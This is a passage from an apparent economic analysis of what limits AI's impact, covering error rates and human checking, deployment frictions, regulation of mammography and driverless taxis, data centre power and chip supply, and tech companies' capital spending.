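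These are mostly parts of a job, and few are likely to make up even 30% of one. The study can't test this because it measures messages, not how much work people finished. OpenAI employees and paid contractors carried it out, and their data doesn't cover other companies' tools.

### Small errors, long tasks and the cost of checking

An AI model that gets each step right with probability r completes n steps without a mistake with probability rⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Its chance of success falls to one half at n = ln 0.5 / ln r, which is about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

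This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, a 1% error rate effectively falls to 0.1%, and the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time. In software, automated tests make such repairs possible. Sales plans have no equivalent test, and the author of one may not learn of a mistake until the customer leaves.

Real errors probably also cluster. If they were independent and equally likely at every stage, a model that succeeds half the time on sixteen-hour tasks should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but METR's figure for 80% success is roughly three hours. One likely reason is that some tasks, even short ones, contain a step the model can't do at all.

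Organisations deal with unreliability by having people check the output, which can use up much of the gain. In the earlier example, 30% of the work became ten times faster. If checking that part takes a third of the time the work originally took, the new total is 0.7 + 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.83 of the old time, and the speed-up drops from 1.37 to 1.20. If checking takes as long as the original work, the total is 1.03 and the process is slower than before.

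Having people handle only the doubtful cases takes less time than having them check every case, provided that mistakes in the rest are quick to fix. Suppose a case takes ten minutes by hand, the AI's own time is negligible, and checking and correcting its answer takes four minutes. Checking every case makes the work 2.5 times as fast. If the AI instead passes the hardest 20% to a person, who does them from scratch, the average falls to two minutes, but nobody checks the other 80%. If 2% of those are wrong and each mistake takes an hour to fix, that adds about one minute to the average, and the work is still 3.4 times as fast as by hand. If each mistake takes ten hours to fix, that adds 9.6 minutes, and the average of 11.6 minutes is longer than doing every case by hand.

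Pereira and colleagues found a median productivity gain of 71% where the AI handled at least 80% of cases alone and people reviewed exceptions or a sample, compared with 30% where a person approved every output. They point out that companies leave AI alone mainly on high-volume tasks where mistakes can be undone, so part of the difference comes from the tasks. A hospital that stopped its doctors from checking AI-written notes would not raise its gain from 30% to 71%, and it would break the rules and let some mistakes reach patients.

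In the NHS chest programme, staff were supposed to look at the AI's reading only after making their own. This guards against careless agreement with the AI, but the tool then can't shorten the reading itself. Any benefit has to come from moving urgent scans up the queue or catching what the first reader missed.

The logistics company's system is 85% accurate, and the company's president had said that 80% would be enough. If 15% of the invoices are wrong, that is about 15,000 a year, or 30 per working day for each of the two remaining employees. They can cope with that, and a wrong invoice is easy to correct, but a pharmacy couldn't operate with the same error rate.

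### Redesigning jobs, and who objects

A translation company in Pereira and colleagues' study tried twice to use AI for recruiting. The first attempt failed because the company had ignored bias in its screening and automated a process that already worked badly. The second time, the chief executive took charge and had the whole process mapped before anyone applied AI. The new system took about a month to build, and the company says it cut the time spent per role from three hours to three minutes.

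Of the successful projects, 61% followed a failed first attempt. Companies rarely include the cost of that failure when they calculate the return on the project that worked. Equipment budgets also leave out most of the complementary investment, which can reach $10 for every $1 spent on technology, according to earlier research that Pereira and colleagues cite.

Legal, personnel, risk and compliance departments were the most frequent source of resistance in these projects, at 35%, ahead of the people who would use the system, at 23%. This makes sense because these departments share the blame for failures but get little credit for successes. Some companies won them over by giving them a part in governing the system or by tying bonuses to AI adoption. Front-line workers' fear of being replaced came up in only two cases, but the interviews were with executives and project leaders, and employees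 may not tell their managers that they are afraid.

Their fears would be reasonable, because job cuts were the main effect on staffing in 45% of the deployments. Employees cooperate more readily where there is more work than they can do. One six-person computer security team, for example, could investigate only the most serious of its 1,500 monthly alerts. With AI sorting the alerts, the team now covers 40,000 a month with the equivalent of one and a half people. The company laid nobody off, and the others moved to work they had never had time for.

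### Could agents avoid most of this?

Many of the delays arise because somebody has to connect the model to each old system. Optimists reasonably argue that an AI agent able to open files, read screens and use ordinary software as an employee does would avoid this work. It would need a login and some instructions, and the old systems could stay as they are.

Several companies have gone part of the way. At the semiconductor manufacturer, engineers investigating a customer's fault used to spend 40 hours collecting information from five or six data stores that belonged to different teams. Agents now do it in under an hour, and the company didn't have to merge the stores. A financial technology company used a coding agent to move millions of lines of old code to a modern system within weeks, replacing the old software instead of working around it. A supermarket chain with about two dozen shops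 lets an AI system decide what to buy and when, and reports 40% less waste and 80% fewer empty shelves.

Agents accounted for a fifth of the deployments that Pereira and colleagues studied, and their median productivity gain was 71%, against 40% for other highly automated systems. This comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on ten agent deployments, all of them successful. The companies had also invested beforehand in data systems and software connections that their agents could use, so these cases don't test the stronger claim that an agent can work without such preparation, using whatever software an organisation already has.

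An agent would also need somebody's permission. A more capable agent could have helped the NHS hospitals fill in their forms and perhaps found the fault that duplicated the scans, but it could not have signed the approvals. A security department may well be slower to approve an agent with an employee's full access than a tool that reads one kind of file. How far AI can take over integration work across a whole economy depends partly on how much better agents get.

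Some evidence suggests that deployment is getting easier. The invoice system took eight weeks and the recruiting system about a month, while the hospitals of 2022–23 needed a year and a half. But hospitals would be slower in any year, and deployment times still vary greatly between organisations. One technology company redesigned its customer support around AI in six months, while a major bank attempting the same said that such projects take it several years.

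Chatterji and colleagues have better evidence of a change over time. The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced for its customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and growth sped up in early 2026 for new and old customers alike. If each organisation were learning at its own pace, the older customers should have sped up earlier. The timing suggests a common cause, such as a better product, and therefore that some frictions lessen when the tools improve. But longer answers to the same questions would also raise the total, and the study doesn't show whether the extra text was useful.

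Lower prices would probably help less. Appel and colleagues compared similar tasks and estimate that a 10% fall in the cost of using Claude for a task would increase its use by only about 3%, though they call this analysis preliminary.

Whether a better model would help depends on the work. For routine tasks such as sorting support requests, 71% of the deployments in Pereira and colleagues' study could have switched models without difficulty, and the choice of model was considered critical in none. For advanced tasks such as complex programming or compliance analysis, only 18% could have done so, and the choice was considered critical in 35%. The companies doing routine work already had a good enough model, so further gains depended mostly on their data, software and staff.

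## How far do law and regulation slow AI down?

An organisation that has sorted out its data and software may still need outside permission to use AI. However good the AI is, a hospital can't let it clear X-rays alone if the health system requires two doctors to read each one. Most of the laws that people blame for slowing AI govern a trade, such as medicine or driving, and delay the use of AI that already exists. Governments have also begun to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. Some politicians want to halt or cap those companies' progress, which is the only one of these measures meant to postpone AGI.

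### Rules on use, rules on developers and proposals to stop

Rules on the use of AI slow its adoption in several ways. Approval rules require sellers to gather evidence before the first sale. Professional licensing reserves some decisions for qualified people, so AI can advise but employers must still pay for those people's time. Liability law makes someone pay for mistakes, and a firm that can't tell who would be liable may wait. Data-protection law limits which records can be given to a model. These rules can delay AGI only indirectly, by reducing what AI laboratories earn.

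Rules on developers mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU AI Act requires makers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Complying takes staff time and could delay a release while a developer finishes its tests, but none of the three laws requires a regulator's permission before training a model. The RAISE Act's revenue threshold is $500 million a year, so its maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. These laws probably have little direct effect on when AGI arrives.

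Some proposals would limit AI capabilities directly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain precursor traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a looser arrangement, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this score misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

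A two-year pause might delay AGI by less than two years. If companies kept buying chips and researchers kept finding better methods during the pause, the first models trained afterwards would make up some of the lost time. Training might also move to countries without a pause. But a cap that lifts only when developers can show their models are safe has no end date, and could last far longer than its supporters expect. No such pause or cap is in force, so neither contributes to the present gap between what AI can do and what it does for the economy.

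### Mammography

Breast screening is a good test of rules on AI use, because the evidence for the AI is unusually strong and neighbouring countries have treated it differently. Screening programmes across Europe normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this method or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One or two radiologists then read the images, depending on the score.

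Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the group screened with AI and 73.8% in the group screened without it. The rest were "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result. Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

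The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, so most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of the 76 extra cancers might have been safe to leave until the next screening, or might never have done harm, so the trial doesn't show how many lives the AI would save. It tested whether the AI method was much worse than double reading, and ruled out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers.

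Swedish regions run their own health services, and many have already started using AI in screening. Sjödin (2025) lists at least six that already had plans to do so in May 2025, eight months before the trial's final results. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, describes the requirements for starting as a "rather low bar", mainly connecting the software to existing systems.

The Swedish method would break the rules in Germany. The G-BA, the committee that decides what public health insurance covers there, requires two doctors to read every mammogram without knowing each other's findings (*Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen*, 2026). They may use AI, but it cannot replace either of them. Screening 100,000 women therefore takes 200,000 readings, and a 44% cut, which would save 88,000 of them, is not allowed. Doctors must also normally read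 the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year to keep their authorisation. If AI took over most of the reading, some doctors would fall below that minimum unless the committee lowered it.

An AI product can win approval before screening guidelines allow its use. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won EU certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. About 97% of mammograms are normal, so this could save a lot of work. But Vara doesn't expect any screening programme to switch immediately, and acknowledges that some national guidelines don't yet allow it.

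The screening programmes have some reason to be cautious, because neither Vara's main study nor the Swedish trial measured what happens when no radiologist reads a mammogram. Vara's study covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. However, The Next Web points out that it tested AI as an aid to double reading, and that radiologists chose when to use it. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

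Britain is waiting for its own trial of AI in breast screening. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend the technology for breast screening in the NHS, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The trial is due to enrol 660,000 women between May 2026 and November 2028 and finish in July 2029, six years after the first Swedish results. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes using AI either as the second reader or as a filter that determines how many people read each image, with at least one person still reading every image.

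This delay provides some information that Sweden's trial couldn't, including what AI would cost the NHS and which of several companies' products works best. It also means a longer wait for help with a shortage of radiologists. Britain has 29% fewer than it needs, and ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* reports that the shortfall may reach 39% by 2029.

In the United States, approval doesn't seem to be the main limit. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared at least 255 AI products for radiology in 2025. In April 2026 the agency refused a petition to exempt several types of these products from review before sale. The review was evidently catching real problems. The agency had looked at every product of one type that it had cleared over several years, and it had put all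 the applications on hold at some point, partly because of weak performance tests or results. Many of those applications came from companies that already had an approved product.

Payment may matter more to an American clinic. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays an average of $126.89 for a screening mammogram in 2026, according to a billing guide from the scanner maker Hologic. The fee includes computer-aided detection "when performed", so the clinic gets the same amount whether or not it uses such software. A clinic that buys the software has to recover the cost by reading scans faster or attracting more patients. Insurers can change this by paying for AI separately. An AI analysis of heart scans got its own billing code in 2024 and a proposed Medicare payment for 2026, according to AAPC's *Identify CCTA Code With AI Analysis in 2026 MPFS Proposed Rule*.

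Liability is harder to settle when no doctor is involved. A court can ask whether two radiologists who missed a cancer took reasonable care, but if software read the scan alone, the patient has to pursue its maker or the clinic that relied on it. A 2024 EU directive makes software companies liable for defective products even when nobody was careless, which helps patients but gives the companies a new risk to insure. Vara's product includes a monitoring system that returns a clinic to full human reading if its cancer detection or recall rates fall outside set limits.

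The EU AI Act has contributed little to these delays, because its duties for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies need permission in each place they operate. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without drivers and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. In August 2023, the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the department suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business the following year, while Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

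Arizona required much less, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before the San Francisco decision. Waymo still took years to extend the service across the metropolitan area, because it had to test its cars on new streets and pay for vehicles and depots. Law explains much of why some cities got driverless taxis before others, but less of why the service grew slowly where it was already legal.

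### Regulation and adoption across the EU

Cette and colleagues tried to estimate what drives AI adoption across a whole economy in a paper published in August 2026 by the Productivity Institute, a British research body. They used Eurostat's business surveys for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which gave 1,400 observations across 24 industries in 15 EU countries. One of their main measures is the share of firms in a country's industry, such as Danish construction, that use at least three types of AI. On average, this share rose from about 3% in 2021 to about 15% in 2025.

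In outline, they fitted this equation:

adoption = a × obstacles + b × skills and organisation + c × policy + d × workers' ages + country, industry and year effects + error.

The country, industry and year effects control for whatever is distinctive about Danish firms, builders or the year 2025. They would also remove the overall effect of a national law, so Cette and colleagues tested whether each law matters more in the industries most exposed to it. For instance, if strict dismissal rules discourage firms from using AI, countries with such rules should lag most in AI use in industries with high staff turnover.

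The table shows the change in the share of firms using at least three types of AI when each driver rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values are spread. The changes are also in standard deviations.

| Driver | Estimated change in adoption | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Computer training and expertise | +0.20 | Strong |
| Organisational capital, mostly management skills | +0.18 | Strong |
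| Public support for innovation | +0.10 | Weak |
| Share of workers aged 25–49 | +0.10 | Moderate |
| Obstacles that firms name | −0.14 | Strong |
| Anticompetitive rules in supplier industries | −0.08 | Weak |
| Dismissal rules × staff turnover | −0.54 | Strong |
| Digital-market regulation × digital intensity | −0.79 | Weak |

The last two numbers aren't comparable with the rest, so they don't show that regulation matters far more than skills. Most of the variation in these combined measures is between whole countries or whole industries. The equation removes that variation, so a full standard deviation is much larger than the differences that remain. Cette and colleagues also describe the result for digital markets as only indicative, because the countries' rules differed little. The finding on dismissal rules is more robust, and it held when they measured exposure in other ways.

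These regulations, all measured before the period studied, cover dismissals, competition in industries such as energy and telecoms, and competition in digital markets. None is specifically about AI, so the results are better evidence that regulation in general slows adoption than that AI regulation does. The results are also correlations, and countries with flexible labour markets may differ from others in ways the equation does not control for.

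### Is regulation a main blocker?

In the data that Cette and colleagues used, close to 10% of firms gave legal, ethical or privacy concerns as reasons for not using AI. Nearly 20% said they lacked data, expertise or compatible equipment, or had no use for AI, and about 4% cited cost. By 2025, legal uncertainty and worries about data security had become the most common obstacles after lack of expertise.

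These complaints don't predict well which firms adopt AI. When Cette and colleagues included the groups of obstacles in the same equation, practical problems were associated with clearly lower adoption (−0.12), while legal, ethical and privacy concerns had a coefficient close to zero (−0.01). Earlier, in the average for 2021–2024, legal and ethical concerns were associated with lower adoption, and practical problems made no clear difference. Cette and colleagues suggest that firms first worried about whether a new technology was safe to use, and later about whether they could make it work.

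Legal uncertainty may still slow adoption. It is associated with lower adoption when it is the only obstacle in the equation, but the obstacles overlap so much that the equation can't isolate its effect. Legal problems can also look like internal ones. In Pereira and colleagues' study, legal and compliance departments often resisted AI projects, and part of their job is to anticipate trouble with regulators and courts.

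Low AI adoption in some lightly regulated work suggests that regulation isn't a main blocker everywhere. Firms don't need a licence to use a model to write a menu or draft a builder's quote, yet in 2025 at most about 5% of EU firms in construction, hotels and restaurants used three or more types of AI, compared with well over 20% in computer services. This comparison is limited evidence about regulation, because AI could greatly speed up the tasks in fewer than 8% of construction jobs, against more than 35% in computer services.

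Finance is a fairer test, since it is heavily regulated and much of its work suits language models. According to the Gallup data, daily AI use is well above that of most industries among US finance employees, though regulation may well restrict what they use it for. Law seems to be a main blocker where it reserves a whole task for a person, as in German breast screening, and a lesser one in ordinary office work.

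Clear rules might even speed adoption by giving buyers a reason to trust what they buy. Interviews with AI managers published by the OECD suggest that data-protection rules like the EU's can make sharing data easier because everyone works to the same standard, though companies operating in several countries must still satisfy each country's version. Cette and colleagues also recommend a clear and stable legal framework, but they couldn't test the idea because they had no measure of how clear a country's laws were.

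The argument is most convincing where buyers can't judge quality for themselves. The FDA refused the exemption for radiology software partly on the grounds that a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether an AI's warning of breast cancer is correct. Without a regulator's review, a hospital would have to run its own trial or take the seller's word. An office manager can judge an AI's drafts of routine letters in an afternoon, and so has much less need for certification.

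## Are electricity and equipment holding AI back?

Even where the law allows AI and customers want it, running it takes computing power, which data centres supply. Companies describe a data centre's size by the electricity it needs. The biggest can now draw about a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). San Diego uses about 0.8 GW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

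### What a data centre needs, and how long each part takes

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that three and a half of these machines, costing about $1.2 billion in total, can make enough chips for a one-gigawatt site that costs roughly $50 billion. The chips also need fast memory, which was the main shortage in January 2026, though Hassabis told Albergotti that "it'll probably be something else tomorrow".

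The chips then need a building, cooling and electricity. Transformers lower the voltage of long-distance power lines to a level a building can use. The table gives typical waits from Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) and SemiAnalysis' *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

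| Item | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, once the developer has permits | 18–24 months | Goldman Sachs |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks (about 2½ years) | Global Data Center Hub |
| Main product lines of GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | 3–4 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Grid connection in several large US cities | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

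Developers can wait for most of these things at the same time, so the waits don't add up. The site opens when the last essential item is ready:

opening date = the latest of (order date + wait) across all items.

If a building takes two years to finish and its transformer takes two and a half years to arrive, a company that starts both today can open six months sooner by ordering the transformer six months earlier, but not by finishing the building early. So companies now order power equipment before they have a customer. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub.

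A large site has dozens of essential parts, so some delay is hard to avoid. If 24 items each have a 98% chance of arriving on time, and delays are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. The developer DataOne promised the first 50 MW at a New Jersey site in four months. The outer shell went up quickly, but suppliers delivered some equipment late and the cooling units took months to install. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

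Builders also need electricians and other skilled workers. Goldman Sachs says shortages of labour and supplies are the most common causes of delay. These shortages threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

### Why power can be scarce without being expensive

A 1 GW site running at full power all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours (1,000 MW × 8,760 hours). At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $0.53 billion a year, or roughly 1% of Patel's $50 billion.

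A cost model from Epoch AI gives a slightly higher bill. It uses a price of $83.40, the average that industrial customers paid in 2024 in the states where companies are building data centres. It also assumes that the computers use 71% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%:

1,000 × 8,760 × 0.71 × 1.14 ≈ 7.09 million megawatt-hours, and 7.09 million × $83.40 ≈ $0.59 billion.

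In the model, owning and running the site costs $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. Electricity is about 7% of that, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 7%.

Patel's $50 billion is probably at the high end. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the leading system of March 2025 needed 300 MW and had hardware worth $7 billion, or $23 billion per gigawatt excluding the building. Epoch AI's model counts 24% of the price of servers and 13% of the price of buildings as an annual cost. If servers make up two-thirds of the purchase price, the model's annual total implies that a site costs at most about $39 billion. Electricity is a small expense at any of these prices.

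The site has to earn about $8.5 billion a year to break even, so a year without power loses it at least that much revenue. That is about fourteen times what a doubled electricity price would cost. The owner loses less if it can put off buying the chips. If the chips have already arrived, they lose value while they sit idle, because newer models keep coming out. A company in this position should be willing to pay well above the grid price for electricity it can have now.

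### Was 2026 a "Year of Delays"?

In December 2025 the investor David Cahn predicted in Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* that the coming year would be the "Year of Delays". Data centres take about two years to build, so the projects announced in 2024 would be due in 2026, and Cahn doubted that suppliers could keep up. TSMC's revenue had grown by 50% since 2022, but its capital expenditure had grown by only 10%. Makers of generators and cooling units might not have built enough factories either. Cahn said that a sign of delays would be hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, storing new chips in warehouses instead of installing them.

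Two months later the data firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30–50% of the data center capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. Companies had scheduled at least 16 GW. Only 5 GW was under construction, and a quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed a source of power, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. But 16 GW was nearly three times what companies had built in 2025, so even if half of it were late, they would still open at least 40% more than the year before.

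Many news outlets turned this into a claim that half of US projects were late or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline counts projects that had no chance of opening in 2026 because they lacked financing, a grid agreement or equipment on order. One developer had promised the first phase of a Texas campus for early 2026 while still looking for a customer. SemiAnalysis forecasts how much capacity hyperscalers will build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026, and it changed that forecast by only about 1% in the six months to June.

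SemiAnalysis sells a rival database, so it has an interest in this dispute. Goldman Sachs used a third dataset and also expects many delays. In the past, about 72% of US data centres due within a year opened on time, but Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity due in the next year to do so. It still forecast in May that the US would add 13.7 GW in 2026, up from 8.5 GW in 2025. Only 2.2 GW of this opened in the first quarter, so meeting the forecast would require an average of 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter.

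Some well-funded projects are in trouble. Oracle's planned site for OpenAI in New Mexico lacks a gas pipeline. The developers had designed two gas-fired power plants to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year each, the threshold for stricter pollution rules. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle switched to much cleaner fuel cells, but these also run on gas, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Federal regulators then opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect any power there until 2029.

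Other cancellations remove less capacity than they seem to. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, but later Epoch AI records list Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user.

Local opposition may become a bigger problem. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that such measures mostly affect places with few projects. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and developers had planned less than 5 MW there. This is less reassuring since the November elections. The analytics firm Orennia estimates that the elections put 191 GW of planned US capacity at new risk, with Texas, Ohio and Georgia the most exposed (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

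However, 191 GW is more than twenty times what the whole country added in 2025, so developers could not have built most of it soon anyway. Many plans are also speculative. By April, companies had asked to connect more than 410 GW of new demand to the main Texas grid, almost five times its record demand.

Computing capacity kept growing despite the delays. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a dip in sales before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

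The largest sites have grown at a similar pace. In November 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW for its computers, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months in power and every seven months in computing capacity. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt has grown by roughly 40% a year.

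Cahn was right that many projects would be late, but more than a quarter of US data centres had also missed their dates in earlier years. He had presented a surge of new capacity and a wave of delays as alternatives, but 2026 brought both. He also expected AGI forecasts to move later because prominent researchers had become more cautious, rather than because of construction delays.

It is harder to tell whether unused chips are piling up in warehouses. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was short of power and finished buildings rather than chips, and that chips would sit idle without them, according to ruima's *AI's bottleneck is power*. Epoch AI's figure for chip sales would include any chips in storage, so it can't rule out a growing stockpile. The growth of the largest sites is better evidence that companies are installing their chips, because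 Epoch AI often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

### Can companies build their way around the shortages?

People who expect power to limit AI before 2030 point to how much more electricity the industry will need. In July 2025 Anthropic forecast that US AI would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028, and warned that the country's energy system wasn't equipped for such rapid growth. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's central projection is that all US data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to the consultancy Stout. That is an average of 74 GW, compared with 20 GW in 2023. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the most binding constraint on US computing capacity.

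New power stations also have to wait to connect to the grid. Grid operators must first study how each one would affect the network, and the typical wait has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. The United States could therefore have enough fuel and turbines but still be unable to deliver the electricity.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that people exaggerate the power bottleneck. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), is that a company able to pay for the chips can probably pay for power too. It can generate its own electricity, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the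 largest campuses proposed in 2025 would run entirely off the grid. Fewer than a tenth of announced projects will generate some or all of their own power, but they make up nearly half of the capacity, according to Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026).

Developers have other workarounds. Some reserve a place in a manufacturer's queue by paying 10–15% in advance, and some buy transformers from Chinese suppliers. Prefabricated sections reduce the number of skilled workers needed on site. Data centres could also use less power when demand on the grid peaks. If they cut their annual consumption by 0.25% in this way, the equivalent of shutting down for about 22 hours a year, the existing grid would have room for another 76 GW. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

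These workarounds have limits. xAI's project was only about a seventh of a gigawatt and used an existing warehouse. Its gas turbines also reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby parts of Memphis rose sharply. Companies that bypass the grid have to wait for turbines instead, and may need a pipeline, as Oracle did. But electricity is such a small part of the total cost that companies can afford some very inefficient solutions. Power shortages seem more likely to delay individual sites by months or years than to put a fixed limit on AI.

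Chip production is harder to work around. The machines that make a gigawatt's worth of chips cost only 2.4% as much as Patel's $50 billion site, so AI companies would pay more for them, but ASML can't quickly make more even at a higher price. ASML and TSMC also have good reason to expand slowly, because they would be left with idle factories if demand fell, and they have so little competition that they lose few customers by waiting.

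Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes a more general argument for a slowdown. AI companies could once rent the computers they needed, but larger models require new data centres and eventually new chip factories, which take longer to build. Investors may also want to see the results of one stage before they pay for the next. If each stage is ten times as large as the last, compute grows about 3.2-fold a year when a stage takes two years (10^(1/2)), but only about 1.8-fold a year when it takes four (10^(1/4)).

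The sites now under construction are consistent with some slowing. If the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 4,000 MW by mid-2028, but the largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. Epoch AI's list includes only projects that have already broken ground, so a company that starts soon and builds quickly could still build a larger one. Developers can also train one model across several sites, so the capacity of the largest site doesn't strictly limit the power available for training.

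Growth at the recent rate can't last long. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by 2025 would take about 30 GW. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled each year, and five more doublings would bring the total to 960 GW by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley's projection implies that all US power stations together will produce about 630 GW on average in 2030. Ostrovsky, who is fairly optimistic about supply, writes that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by then if the trend continues. If even half of the 960 GW were in the United States, they would need nearly five times that amount, so the 100 GW figure implies slower growth, although Ostrovsky doesn't say so. The two sides may therefore disagree mainly about when growth will slow and whether power will be the cause.

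The economic historian Carl-Benedikt Frey thinks scarcity could lead to more efficient AI. In the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity*, he says plentiful investment has let companies improve AI by making it bigger. With less capital, they would have to concentrate on models that learn from less data and use less computing and energy, and power would become less of a bottleneck. Frey compares this with the steam engine, which people associate with James Watt because he made it energy-efficient, and says AI has not yet had a similar breakthrough.

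The cost and energy needed to reach a given level of AI ability are falling fast, but Ostrovsky notes that larger models and growing demand have more than cancelled out the savings. This fits Frey's argument fairly well, because companies with less money could not keep expanding, so further savings would reduce their total power use. They would probably try to save on chips, which cost far more than electricity, but a model that needs fewer chips usually needs less power too.

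Less capital could also make efficient methods harder to find. AI companies use several times as much computing power on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training of the models they release, and a company short of money might cut the experiments first.

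## Can investors keep paying for the build-out?

A few profitable technology companies paid for most of the early AI boom out of their own earnings, but they can no longer do so. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in. The difference has to come from savings or outside investors. If those investors lost interest, construction would slow even where chips, power and permits were available.

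### What the companies spend

Wachter and Wachter took the capital expenditure of the five biggest spenders from their accounts and forecasts.

| Year | Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
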